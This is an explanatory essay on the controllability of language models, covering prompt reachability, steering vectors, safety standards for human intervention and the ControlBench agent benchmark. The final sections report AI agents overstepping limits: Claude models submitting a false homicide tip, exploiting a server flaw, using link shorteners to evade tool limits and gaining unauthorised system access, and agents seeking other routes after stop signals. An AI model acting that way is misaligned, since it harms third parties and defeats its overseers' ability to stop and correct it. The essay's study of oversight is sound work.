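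The theorem covers one self-attention layer, while a language model has many, with other nonlinear operations between them. Bhargava and colleagues describe extending it to several layers as an open problem. The theorem also concerns an exact output vector. A model produces a given word whenever that word has the highest score, and many vectors can give it the highest score, so ruling out one vector doesn't show that the word is unreachable.

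The experiments on complete models used Falcon-7b and Llama-7b, which have about 7 billion weights each, and Falcon-40b, which has about 40 billion. The starting texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage and target token, an automated search looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the most likely next token.

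The targets were of three kinds: the token that came next in the article, each of the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities, and tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, each with equal probability. The table gives the share of targets reached, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | 97.16% (5,000) | 98.64% (5,000) | 97.00% (500) |
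| The model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.39% (1,875) | 85.49% (1,875) | 85.71% (750) |
| Any token, drawn evenly | 46.43% (616) | Not tested | Not tested |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because language models are trained largely to predict the true next token. The last row is more surprising, because some of the tokens reached were among those Falcon-7b had ranked least likely, and they did not need longer prompts than the others. For the true next token, each additional prompt token cut the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, at least up to ten tokens.

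All these figures are lower bounds, because a suitable prompt may have existed even where the search failed.

Better search may not fully solve this. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length yields a given answer is NP-complete under greedy decoding. A proposed prompt is therefore easy to check, but nobody knows a method that settles every such question quickly. This is a worst-case result, and the proof of their main theorem builds transformers that encode a hard logic puzzle. Questions about a particular trained model could be easier.

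Under greedy decoding, a prompt counts as a success if it makes the target the most likely token, even if the target's probability is only 5 per cent. A program that samples from the model's probabilities would then write a different token 19 times out of 20. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* lists control of the whole probability distribution as an open question.

The biggest limitation is probably that the target is a single token. A reply from the mail agent that begins with "Your" may still refuse the refund. The models are also small and date from 2023. *GenCtrl* tested more recent models on simple requests and found them rarely controllable.

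### Whether meaningless text should count

Soatto and colleagues considered only meaningful sentences. They argued that nearly all sequences are gibberish, so controllability over arbitrary sequences isn't the property of interest. Bhargava and colleagues objected that this restriction excludes unusual inputs and outputs, which makes the results hard to apply in practice. They allow meaningless text as both input and output.

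Bhargava and colleagues have the better argument about inputs. Automated searches can find effective prompts that nobody would think of writing, and a user can paste one into a chat window. A theory that ignores such prompts will underestimate which outputs are reachable. Soatto and colleagues accept that arbitrary inputs could give an adversary more power, and they recommend safeguards on inputs as well as outputs.

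The restriction makes more sense for outputs. A token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary will usually be an absurd continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and few people would mind being unable to produce it. The 46 per cent figure therefore probably understates control over sensible text. The 97 per cent figure can't replace it, because it covers only the article's actual continuation and leaves out other sensible ones.

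This also explains most of the apparent conflict between the two teams' conclusions. Soatto and colleagues assume that some prompt exists for every meaning, and they don't require it to be short. Bhargava and colleagues count how often a search finds a very short prompt that produces one exact token.

### Longer outputs

The number of possible prompts limits how many longer texts they can produce. Under greedy decoding from a fixed starting text, each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of up to ten tokens can therefore produce at most about 50,000¹⁰ different texts. There are 50,000¹¹ texts of eleven tokens, so at most about one in 50,000 of them is reachable. For texts of twelve tokens, the limit is about one in 2.5 billion.

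Yu and colleagues prove a version that also covers random sampling. If the prompt is limited to, say, half the length of the answer, then for any fixed probability there are long answers that no such prompt produces with at least that probability. They also show that a short prompt's average effect per token shrinks as the answer gets longer.

A counting argument rules out control over all strings, but not necessarily over all meanings, because there are far fewer meanings than strings. Soatto and colleagues therefore need their restriction, since without it their conclusion would fail for short prompts.

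Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) tested longer outputs directly in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* Instead of words, they used soft prompts, which are vectors that a computer can adjust freely without matching them to tokens. Soft prompts can produce every text that word prompts of the same length can, and more, so if no soft prompt of a given length can produce a text, no word prompt of that length can either.

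Their upper limit comes from counting too. Each vector has d entries, and the model can distinguish only a limited number of values in each, say q. A prompt of m vectors therefore allows at most q^(dm) distinguishable inputs. With a vocabulary of v tokens, some texts must be unreachable once their length exceeds

m · d · ln(q) / ln(v)

and beyond that point the reachable share falls exponentially. If a vector has 1,000 entries with 1,000 distinguishable values each, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the limit is 600 tokens of text per vector.

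Meyer and colleagues tested models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, all with at most about 3 billion weights. For each combination of prompt length and text length, they took 20 target texts and checked whether an optimised soft prompt made the model reproduce the text exactly under greedy decoding. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. That length was almost exactly proportional to the number of vectors in the prompt, which ranged from one to five. It was greater for passages from books than for random tokens, probably because the model can predict part of an ordinary sentence without the soft prompt.

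For book passages, the theoretical limit on length per vector was about 8 to 20 times the length achieved in the experiments. More realistic assumptions about how models use their vectors reduced the gap to between 4.6 and 10.8 times. Some of the remaining gap may come from soft prompts that the search missed.

The greedy results also limit which texts can meet Soatto and colleagues' requirement of near-certainty. Meyer and colleagues point out that a text no prompt can produce under greedy decoding can't have a probability above 50 per cent under random sampling. If the whole text has a probability above one half, so does each token given the tokens before it, and greedy decoding would choose them all. This holds for exact texts but not for meanings, because a meaning can be nearly certain even when each of its many wordings is unlikely.

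Longer prompts remove some of these limits but can leave the query with little effect on the output. Yu and colleagues prove that if a prompt is sufficiently longer than the answer, the model will give that answer nearly the same probability for any two queries of equal length that end in the same token. This helps someone who wants one fixed output from many starting texts, but it is a problem for someone who wants an assistant to answer the question it is given. Their theorem doesn't specify how long a prompt would have to be for this to happen in any particular commercial model.

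There is no agreed limit on what prompts of unlimited length can produce. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer can, with the right prompt, compute any function that a computer can. That transformer is specially constructed, and the proof doesn't show that any trained model has this ability. Meyer and colleagues argue instead that a transformer can produce only finitely many texts, however long the prompt. Their argument requires a stronger assumption about precision, roughly that the model can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors form nearly the same overall mixture.

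To illustrate this, Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent on short strings and collapsed beyond a length that varied between models. But training had covered only short strings, and a model that fails to copy a string might still produce it from a different prompt. They leave a proper test of the unlimited-prompt bound to future work.

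## How reliably do models do what a prompt or steering vector asks?

People who use language models ask for what they want and rarely search for strange strings of tokens that would work better. Steerability researchers therefore test interventions that people might actually use, and measure how often and how closely the output matches the request.

This approach grew out of work on controllable text generation. In 2019, researchers at Salesforce trained a model called CTRL on text labelled with codes for its source or style, so a user could start a prompt with "Reviews" to get something like a review. PPLM, another method from 2019, did not change the model's weights. A small classifier scored the text for topic or tone, and at each step PPLM shifted the model's activations in the direction that raised the score. Plain-language requests have since largely replaced control codes, and activation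 steering now usually just adds a vector computed in advance.

### Asking for a value and measuring the reply

*GenCtrl* estimates how far plain requests control a model. It treats a conversation as a dialogue process that starts from some initial text. The user supplies an input at each turn, and the model's reply depends on everything before it. A readout then turns the reply into a measurement, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1.

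In the formality test, the initial text is a conversation opener written by another model. The user asks for a story with a randomly drawn percentage of formality, and a scoring network rates the reply. If the reply misses the target, the user sends a templated message telling the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and giving the requested and measured percentages. This continues for up to five turns. For a given opener, the user varies only the number in the first request.

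Formality is a continuous score, so the toolkit divides its range into bins. The tolerance used in the experiments gives ten. A bin counts as reachable from an opener if a random request produces a score in that bin with probability at least p. The α-controllable set contains every bin that is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of openers, or at least 90 per cent of them when α = 0.1.

One theorem gives the number of dialogues to run from each opener. If a bin has probability p or more, m independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that below a chosen error δ_R, it is enough that

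m ≥ ln(δ_R / N) / ln(1 − p)

with m also no smaller than N. For ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the formula gives 179.6, so each opener needs 180 dialogues.

The other theorem gives the number of openers, k. The algorithm keeps only the bins that it reached from every opener it tried. A bin that is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of all openers passes k such trials with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, provided the reachability estimates are accurate. The theorem requires

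k ≥ ln(ε · δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated weight of wrongly kept bins and δ_C is the chance of exceeding it. With α = 0.1 and both of the others at 0.05, this comes to 56.9, or 57 openers.

The whole estimate therefore takes 180 × 57 = 10,260 dialogues. Its overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ = 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 90 per cent. The target in the published experiments is 95 per cent, which takes about 12,400 dialogues if the permitted error is divided so as to keep that number as low as possible. Because neither theorem assumes anything about how the model works, the method uses more dialogues than it needs. In a check on Gemma3-4B, the formula gave 104 dialogues, but about 40 were enough.

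The guarantee protects against calling a bin controllable when it isn't, but much less against the opposite mistake. The method can produce false negatives, although a footnote in *GenCtrl* claims it has none. Suppose a bin is reachable from 95 per cent of openers and never comes up from the rest. It belongs in the α-controllable set for α = 0.1, yet a sample of 57 openers will avoid all the bad ones only about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁷). The rest of the time, the algorithm excludes the bin, so a single bad opener can lead to a verdict of "not fully controllable".

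### Reaching a value is not the same as hitting it

In a test of formality, three models with 3 to 4 billion weights (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) all leaned towards formal text when given no examples, and none was fully controllable within five turns. When the first request included five sample texts with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't.

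Calibration, meaning that the output matches the requested value, is separate from coverage. A model that inverted every request, writing at 0.8 when asked for 0.2, would cover the whole range but miss by 0.5 on average. With five examples, Qwen3-4B did well on calibration too, with a median error of 0.09 across openers.

Qwen3-4B's replies suggest that it reached the requested formality mostly by imitating the sample sentences. When the user asked for 25.65 per cent formality, the model took the sample sentence closest to that level, "Wow I'm so tired", and added a complaint about the weather. This scored 12.27 per cent, and after one round of feedback a reworded complaint scored 25.24. When the user asked for 96.31 per cent, the model produced variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location" until the turns ran out, and all of them scored above 99.6 per cent. The feedback included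 the exact error, but the model apparently couldn't make a change that small.

Larger models covered more of the range. Their calibration improved less, and mostly among the smaller models. Without examples, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. The paper compares this with 0.33 for choosing formality at random, but always writing at 0.5, whatever the request, would also miss by 0.25. Unlike that constant output, Qwen3's formality tended to rise with the requested level.

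Success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. Qwen3-4B was perfect when asked for an odd or even number, but when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, it covered only 7 per cent of the range. It often fell back on stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B covered 61 per cent. Low coverage is partly to be expected, because the range has about 80 bins. Even a model that always produced what was requested would put only 1.25 per cent of its replies in each bin. That is below the cutoff of p = 0.05, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that sampling will find bins this small. But this can't explain the gap between the two models, since both were tested the same way.

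SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but it failed the controllability test. By contrast, two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced was almost unrelated to the level requested (correlations below 0.1). The main text of *GenCtrl* calls saturation "not controllable", although by the paper's own definition these two models are controllable but uncalibrated. A user who wants 30 per cent saturation could get it from them only by generating images and measuring them until one fits.

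Results were somewhat better for controlling the number of objects in an image. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects of a named kind, FLUX-s had a median error of about 3.5 objects, while random counts would be off by about 7. These trials all began from the same blank state, so they test reachability, not controllability.

### Why sampling and searching can disagree

*GenCtrl* defines the reachable set in the usual way, but its experiments estimate a narrower set, the values that appear reasonably often when a user fills in a fixed template with random numbers. The researchers checked by hand that some input could produce the requested formality levels, including 0 and 1, so a model can fail the test on a value it is known to be able to produce.

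Bhargava and colleagues instead searched for any prompt that worked, however odd. If one prompt in a million made a certain model write with a formality below 0.1, a good search might find it. A sample of 180 prompts would include such a prompt only about 0.02 per cent of the time, so a researcher who relied on sampling would almost certainly conclude that the bin was unreachable. Both results would be correct, because they describe the same model under different sets of inputs.

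So neither kind of result can replace the other. If a firm wants to know whether its staff can get polite replies by asking for them, it should sample the sort of request that staff write, since a search that finds some unreadable prompt is almost no help. If the firm wants to be sure that no message can produce a certain reply, testing thousands of ordinary requests gives only weak evidence.

Sampling results also depend on the exact template. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution of inputs, a different readout or different openers. In its own experiments, adding five examples to the first message changed the verdict on Qwen3-4B's formality from partly to fully controllable.

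### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering bypasses the prompt. To steer towards formality, a researcher runs the model on a set of formal texts and a set of informal ones, and records the activations at some layer. Subtracting the average for the informal texts from the average for the formal ones gives a steering vector v. While the model answers a new prompt, a program replaces each activation vector h at that layer with

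h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength of the push (it has nothing to do with the α in *GenCtrl*), and a negative α pushes the other way.

A large α has side effects, and a toy model with two numbers per activation shows one likely reason. Let the first number represent formality and the second what the user asked about. If h is (0.5, 2), v is (1, 0) and α is 4, then h′ is (4.5, 2). The second number is unchanged, but transformers typically rescale activations to a standard size before each layer's main computations. If the activation is rescaled to length 1, its second number is 0.97 without steering, 0.41 at α = 4 and only 0.05 at α = 40, which leaves the model little information about the question. In real models, the directions for different concepts also overlap, so steering along one directly changes others.

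*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each of 500 concepts, the models answered general instructions while a prompt, extra training or a steering vector pushed them to include the concept. Another language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, answering the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

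| Method | What it changes | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text, with an added instruction that another model wrote | 0.894 |
| LoRA | The model's behaviour, through a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with a vector trained on example replies | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, with a vector made by subtracting averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, with a vector found without labelled examples | 0.165 |

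Raising the strength made every steering method worse at following the instruction. In earlier layers, the concept also became weaker in the replies past a certain strength. The vectors scored this badly even though Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. Prompting scored highest, but its average was still less than half the maximum score.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Someone then has to label each feature with its concept, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that bad labels were a large part of the problem. They relabelled features by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the forums they used,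 steering then came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, but not to the prompting score. This partly rehabilitates the method, but only for features that passed a strict selection. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products. They also found that the judging model gave a zero to some replies that plainly contained the concept, so some of the measured failures were judging errors.

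Other results are more favourable to steering. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) added a separate concept vector at every layer, learned from as few as 64 labelled prompts. With these vectors they could steer models towards other human languages, programming languages or Shakespearean English, and could combine several concepts at once. The right steering strength differed between concepts and between models, so users have to tune it for each. UC San Diego, describing the later version of this work, reports that newer and larger models were more steerable, and that the researchers could not test closed commercial models.

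Size may also help a model recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrected itself after going off topic, even while the steering was still on. In one case, they steered it towards talking about body positions while it answered a mathematics question. Their vectors came from a single layer, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues steered at all layers, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict, but they make it hard to accept as a general rule that larger models are more steerable.

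### Steering with feedback

A fixed αv shifts the model's activations by the same amount whether or not the shift is needed. Control engineers would call this open-loop control, and several groups have tried adding feedback.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary steering to a proportional controller, which pushes in proportion to the current error. Such controllers tend to settle short of the target. Suppose a room loses 2 degrees at each step, and its heater adds half the gap between the current and desired temperatures. The room will settle 4 degrees too cold, because the heater replaces the lost 2 degrees only when the gap is 4. An integral term fixes this by adding heat in proportion to the sum of all past gaps, so the heat keeps growing until the gap closes. This tends to overshoot the target. A derivative term reduces the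 overshoot by responding to how fast the gap is changing.

In their version, the model's layers replace time steps, and the error is the average difference between the desired and actual activations at each layer. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the error under proportional steering levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed this remaining error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. They report better results than earlier steering methods on models with up to 14 billion weights.

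But Nguyen and colleagues calculate these errors in advance, as averages over a set of training prompts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that this makes the method effectively open loop again, since it doesn't respond to the prompt the model is actually processing. The objection seems right, because feedback requires measuring the current error.

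Their alternative measures how strongly the desired feature is present at each layer as the model runs. If the target is 6, an activation that measures 2 gets four times the correction of one that measures 5. To decide how to apply the correction, they approximate each layer by a linear system and use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for balancing the remaining error against the size of the intervention. They report that it beats earlier methods at reducing toxic text and introducing arbitrary concepts, among other tasks. The approach comes fairly directly from control theory, and it depends on their finding that a layer responds to small changes in much the same way across different activations.

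The controller still gets its feedback from an internal measurement, not from the text. If the vector for formality is a poor guide to how formal people find the writing, the controller can hit its target at every layer and the letter will still seem too formal or too casual. Behaviour itself is easier to measure in robots. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies steering to models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. Steering at a constant strength often made these robots worse at finishing their tasks, so the method adjusts the strength over time with the same three terms. The derivative term matters because abrupt changes in strength can make the robot's movements oscillate.

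### Internal states that no prompt produces

Steering can put a model into internal states that no prompt would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this under fairly mild assumptions. There are only so many prompts, and each produces one set of activations, so the activations prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a random steering vector to one of these points will almost surely not land on another, just as adding a random decimal to a whole number will almost surely not give a whole number. The paper extends the proof to steering vectors calculated in the usual way, as the difference between average activations.

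In further tests on three small models, a search through the vocabulary recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations every time. With steered activations, the search failed at the first token, and the nearest match was usually the original prompt. Adding up to 64 worked examples to the prompt eventually made the model behave like the steered one, but it also moved the activations further from the steered ones.

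The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits what one can conclude from it. It also holds for a random vector too small to change any word of the output. Many different activations lead to the same next token, so a prompt may well produce the same text as steering does, but through different activations, as seems to have happened in the worked examples. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that interventions with the same effect on behaviour can have different internal representations.

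Mishra and colleagues are therefore justified in warning that success with a steering vector doesn't prove that a prompt could do the same. Their theorem doesn't rule it out either. Whether a prompt could produce the same output depends on how close its activations can come to the steered ones, which the paper leaves to future work, and on how close they need to be.

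## Controllability as people's ability to intervene

In safety standards, controllability means that someone in charge can step in while a system is running and change what happens next. The definitions use little mathematics and often refer to switches, handovers and reaction times.

### The ISO/IEC specification

ISO/IEC's specification, published in April 2024 as guidance for anyone who develops or uses AI systems, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a monitoring program. To be controllable, a system must represent its state to the controller well enough to be controlled, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

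A control point is any part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. The mail agent has at least three: the chat window, the administrator's account and the hold on outgoing mail. Control passes from one controller to another when the first releases a set of control points and the second takes them over. This transfer doesn't by itself change what the system does. If the office manager goes on leave and gives her deputy the administrator's password, the agent keeps working as before.

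The cost of control includes the time, energy and other resources an intervention uses, as well as its side effects. Suppose the manager ends the agent's process when it has sent an apology to 80 of 200 customers. The cost includes the 120 customers who haven't received one and the work of identifying them. The specification also defines an atomic operation as one that a system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. Sending 200 separate emails is not atomic, so a stop can leave the job partly done.

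A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or can't execute feasible instructions, perhaps because of a broken connection or a defect. Summer Yue's email agent was out of control in this sense if only her phone counts as a control point, but not if the computer that hosted the agent counts too, since she ran to it and ended the processes there. Whether a system is out of control can therefore depend on which control points its controller can reach.

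The ISO/IEC specification describes a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible. The second counts as external to the first because, in the specification's terms, an AI system does not control itself. Corrigibility, a model's own disposition to accept correction, could help make a system controllable, but the specification assigns control to the system around the model.

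### Borrowed words

The specification defines control as monitoring the output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch, which is feedback. It also borrows "state" and "observation" from engineering, but it uses "state" much more loosely than Kalman did, to mean one of several stages of operation. The mail agent might have five states: idle, reading, drafting, sending and paused. ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose states that are meaningful for the system's purpose and last long enough to test. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, for instance through logs, and a defined set of operations should bring the system into it.

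Kalman's state has to include everything from the past that affects what the system will do next, and these stages leave most of that out. Yue reports that her agent lost an instruction when the program shortened its history. The agent was at the same stage before and after, so an observer who could see only the stage would have missed the loss.

Neither the definition nor the two conditions involve a rank test or a reachable set. The recommendation about entering states comes closest. A designer could draw the mail agent's five stages and check that a stop instruction leads from each of them to "paused", without writing down equations for the model inside, as Kalman's test would require. That is an advantage because ISO/IEC considers controllability important for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or verify.

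But meeting the two conditions proves much less than passing the rank test. A system that displays "running" or "paused" and accepts a single instruction, "pause", arguably meets both conditions. It would presumably rank low under the specification's clause on levels of controllability.

### Drivers and malfunctioning cars

In the car industry, controllability depends on how many people could avoid being hurt. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a power-steering motor cutting out in a bend. Engineers rate each hazard on how badly it could injure someone, how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the hazard matters, and how controllable it is. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) explains that these ratings together determine a required safety level from A to D, with D the most stringent.

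ISO 26262 rates controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 is the least controllable. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, describes controllability as the extent to which people in danger can still avoid injury by reacting in time. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the standard's threshold for C2 is that at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm.

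People can avert the harm without controlling the car, as in Kugler Maag's example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. That wouldn't count as controllability in the ISO/IEC specification, because the pedestrian gives the car no instructions. Each controllability rating applies to a particular hazard, so the same car might be C1 for one fault and C3 for another.

A poor controllability rating raises the safety level that the design must meet, but it doesn't keep the car off the road. Engineers must do more to prevent faults that drivers are less able to handle. The method is inexact, and Electronic Design notes that it requires many assumptions even with the standard's guidance.

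EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work* says that controllability is always C3, the worst class, if a car has no driver, and that automated vehicles are causing the definition to be reconsidered. By the same reasoning, a mail agent that runs overnight would be C3 however good its stop button was, because nobody would be there to press it.

### What an intervention depends on

An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect first:

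time to notice + time to get to a control point + time to take effect < time until the harm

The mail agent takes three seconds to send a reply and the server holds it for one minute, so the manager has 63 seconds to catch a mistake. She needs 20, 15 to notice the mistake and five to cancel the message. If she is at lunch and has left a temp in charge, he notices just as quickly but has to phone her for the administrator's password, which takes 50 seconds. With another five to cancel the message, he needs 70 seconds in total and is seven seconds too late.

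The manager may also fail to stop the message when she is at her desk. Suppose her stop button ends the agent's process but doesn't affect the mail server. The agent halts immediately, but the message is already waiting on the server and still goes out. The agent has accepted and executed the instruction, as the second ISO/IEC condition requires, but the instruction needed to go to the mail server.

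The model is identical in all these cases, so testing it alone could not distinguish them. Human controllability depends on the whole arrangement of people, permissions, timing and equipment, so a firm can lose it by changing the staff rota.

European law covers several of these elements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. That seems right, because a stop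 button makes oversight possible, but someone still has to watch the system and be allowed to press it.

### Five requirements and 900 tasks

Li and colleagues argue that AI developers should treat controllability as a goal in its own right, alongside alignment, which they describe as training models to follow human preferences and safety policies. They define a controllable system as one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain with explicit signals while it runs, and that stays useful when nobody is sending such signals. Without the requirement to stay useful, an agent could be easy to stop simply because it never does anything.

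They set five requirements:

- Authority: signals with higher priority override the agent's ordinary task.
- Interruptibility: a stop takes effect in time, and the agent doesn't continue through another tool or by delegating the work.
- Runtime enforceability: forbidden actions are blocked during use, instead of merely being discouraged in training.
- Persistence: a restriction continues to hold through long conversations and attempts to override it.
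- Auditability: logs allow people to inspect afterwards what happened and why.

By Yue's account, her agent failed the persistence requirement. To meet the requirements, Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that sits between an agent and its tools and could block, pause or end the agent's actions. They describe this layer as a design target and haven't built it.

A good reason to distinguish controllability from alignment is that alignment shapes what a system does by default, and people need controllability when that default turns out to be wrong. This is also a reply to the objection that a sufficiently aligned model would defer to its overseers anyway. Li and colleagues use a benchmark called ControlBench to test whether today's aligned agents actually lack controllability.

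ControlBench has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories. In principle, each task combines an objective, a control condition such as a stop signal or a limit on permissions, a forbidden behaviour, and a criterion for judging the result. The researchers generated candidate tasks with a language model, using techniques for tricking models into harmful behaviour. They filtered the candidates using a model as a judge, and human annotators revised and selected the final set.

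OpenClaw agents running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, received the tasks. The agents could run commands, edit files and use the web inside isolated containers that held fake passwords and keys. Some agents had no added safeguards. Others had SafeSkills, a set of publicly available safety add-ons, or AutoSkills, a system that selects safety instructions for each task and writes new ones from earlier failures. Another model then judged each session from its record.

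Li and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the share of tasks on which an agent went ahead anyway, and they interpret it as how often the agent failed to yield.

| Tasks | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Establishing lasting unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

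The overall rates correspond to about 45 fewer failures with SafeSkills and 36 fewer with AutoSkills. The safeguards may not account for all of this small improvement. Agents without them had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while agents with them had 600 seconds and up to five retries, which left less time to complete a forbidden task.

AutoSkills also had advantages. It started with nine instructions covering standard kinds of risk, and it searched for relevant ones using labels for each task's category and the type of trick involved, which a safeguard in a real office wouldn't have. But AutoSkills works by adding text to a file that the agent reads, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three set-ups guarantees a binding stop. The results are therefore evidence that further instructions do little to restrain an agent, and they don't show whether an off switch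 outside the agent would work.

### Stopping or refusing

Suppose one agent does whatever its authorised user asks, including installing a key that gives a stranger permanent access, but halts as soon as the user tells it to. A second agent refuses every harmful request, but if someone tells it to stop halfway through sorting a mailbox, it finishes the job. The first is more controllable in the ISO/IEC sense, even though it would get the worst possible score on a benchmark of harmful requests and the second would get a perfect one.

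ControlBench seems to be mostly a benchmark of this kind. None of the six sample tasks that Li and colleagues print includes a stop signal. One asks the agent to add a key for permanent remote access, and another asks it to act as a Linux specialist and inspect low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict. The researchers give the agent a prompt and let it run, and they don't describe anyone intervening partway through. A judging model then decides whether the agent's behaviour was harmful. Its listed inputs are the attack's goal and category and the record of the session, but not the control condition.

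The figure of 0.63 is particularly hard to interpret as a failure to yield. Those agents had no added safety instructions, so unless the task contained a restriction, they had only their own training to yield to. An honest administrator might also ask for help with a driver conflict, and an agent that agreed would be doing its job. Such requests could explain part of the 0.93 for gathering internal information.

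Li and colleagues report that agents acknowledged restrictions and stop signals and then looked for other routes to the goal, so some sessions must have included stop signals. But they give no separate rate for tasks with a stop signal. At best, ControlBench measures whether existing restrictions hold when a prompt pushes against them. That covers the word "constrainable" in their definition but leaves "interruptible" largely untested.

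A researcher could test stopping on a harmless task, for example by asking the mail agent to file 500 messages, sending a stop signal after 200, and counting how many more it files. Repeating this with signals sent through the chat window and through the operating system would show which control points work. Runs without a signal would test the other half of the definition, that the agent stays useful when nobody intervenes.

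### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real cases to which the two ISO/IEC conditions can be applied. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to evade limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

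One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on July 18 when it submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission.

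The arrangement failed the first ISO/IEC condition because, even if a log recorded the submission as it happened, no controller saw it in time to prevent it. A log that someone reads in October may satisfy Li and colleagues' auditability requirement, but by then it is too late to intervene in what happened in July.

The same gap appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 session transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January, which the company found only after staff identified a further set of transcripts in August.

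The tip provides no evidence about the second condition, because nobody told Claude to stop, and it might have obeyed at once if someone had. The link-shortening cases are more informative. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The limits in the fetching tool applied to Claude directly, and it got past them, so they failed as enforceable constraints in Li and colleagues' sense. Whether the second ISO/IEC condition also failed depends on whether a limit built into a tool counts as an instruction from a controller. A fee on someone else's website clearly doesn't count as one, because the website's owner isn't Claude's controller.

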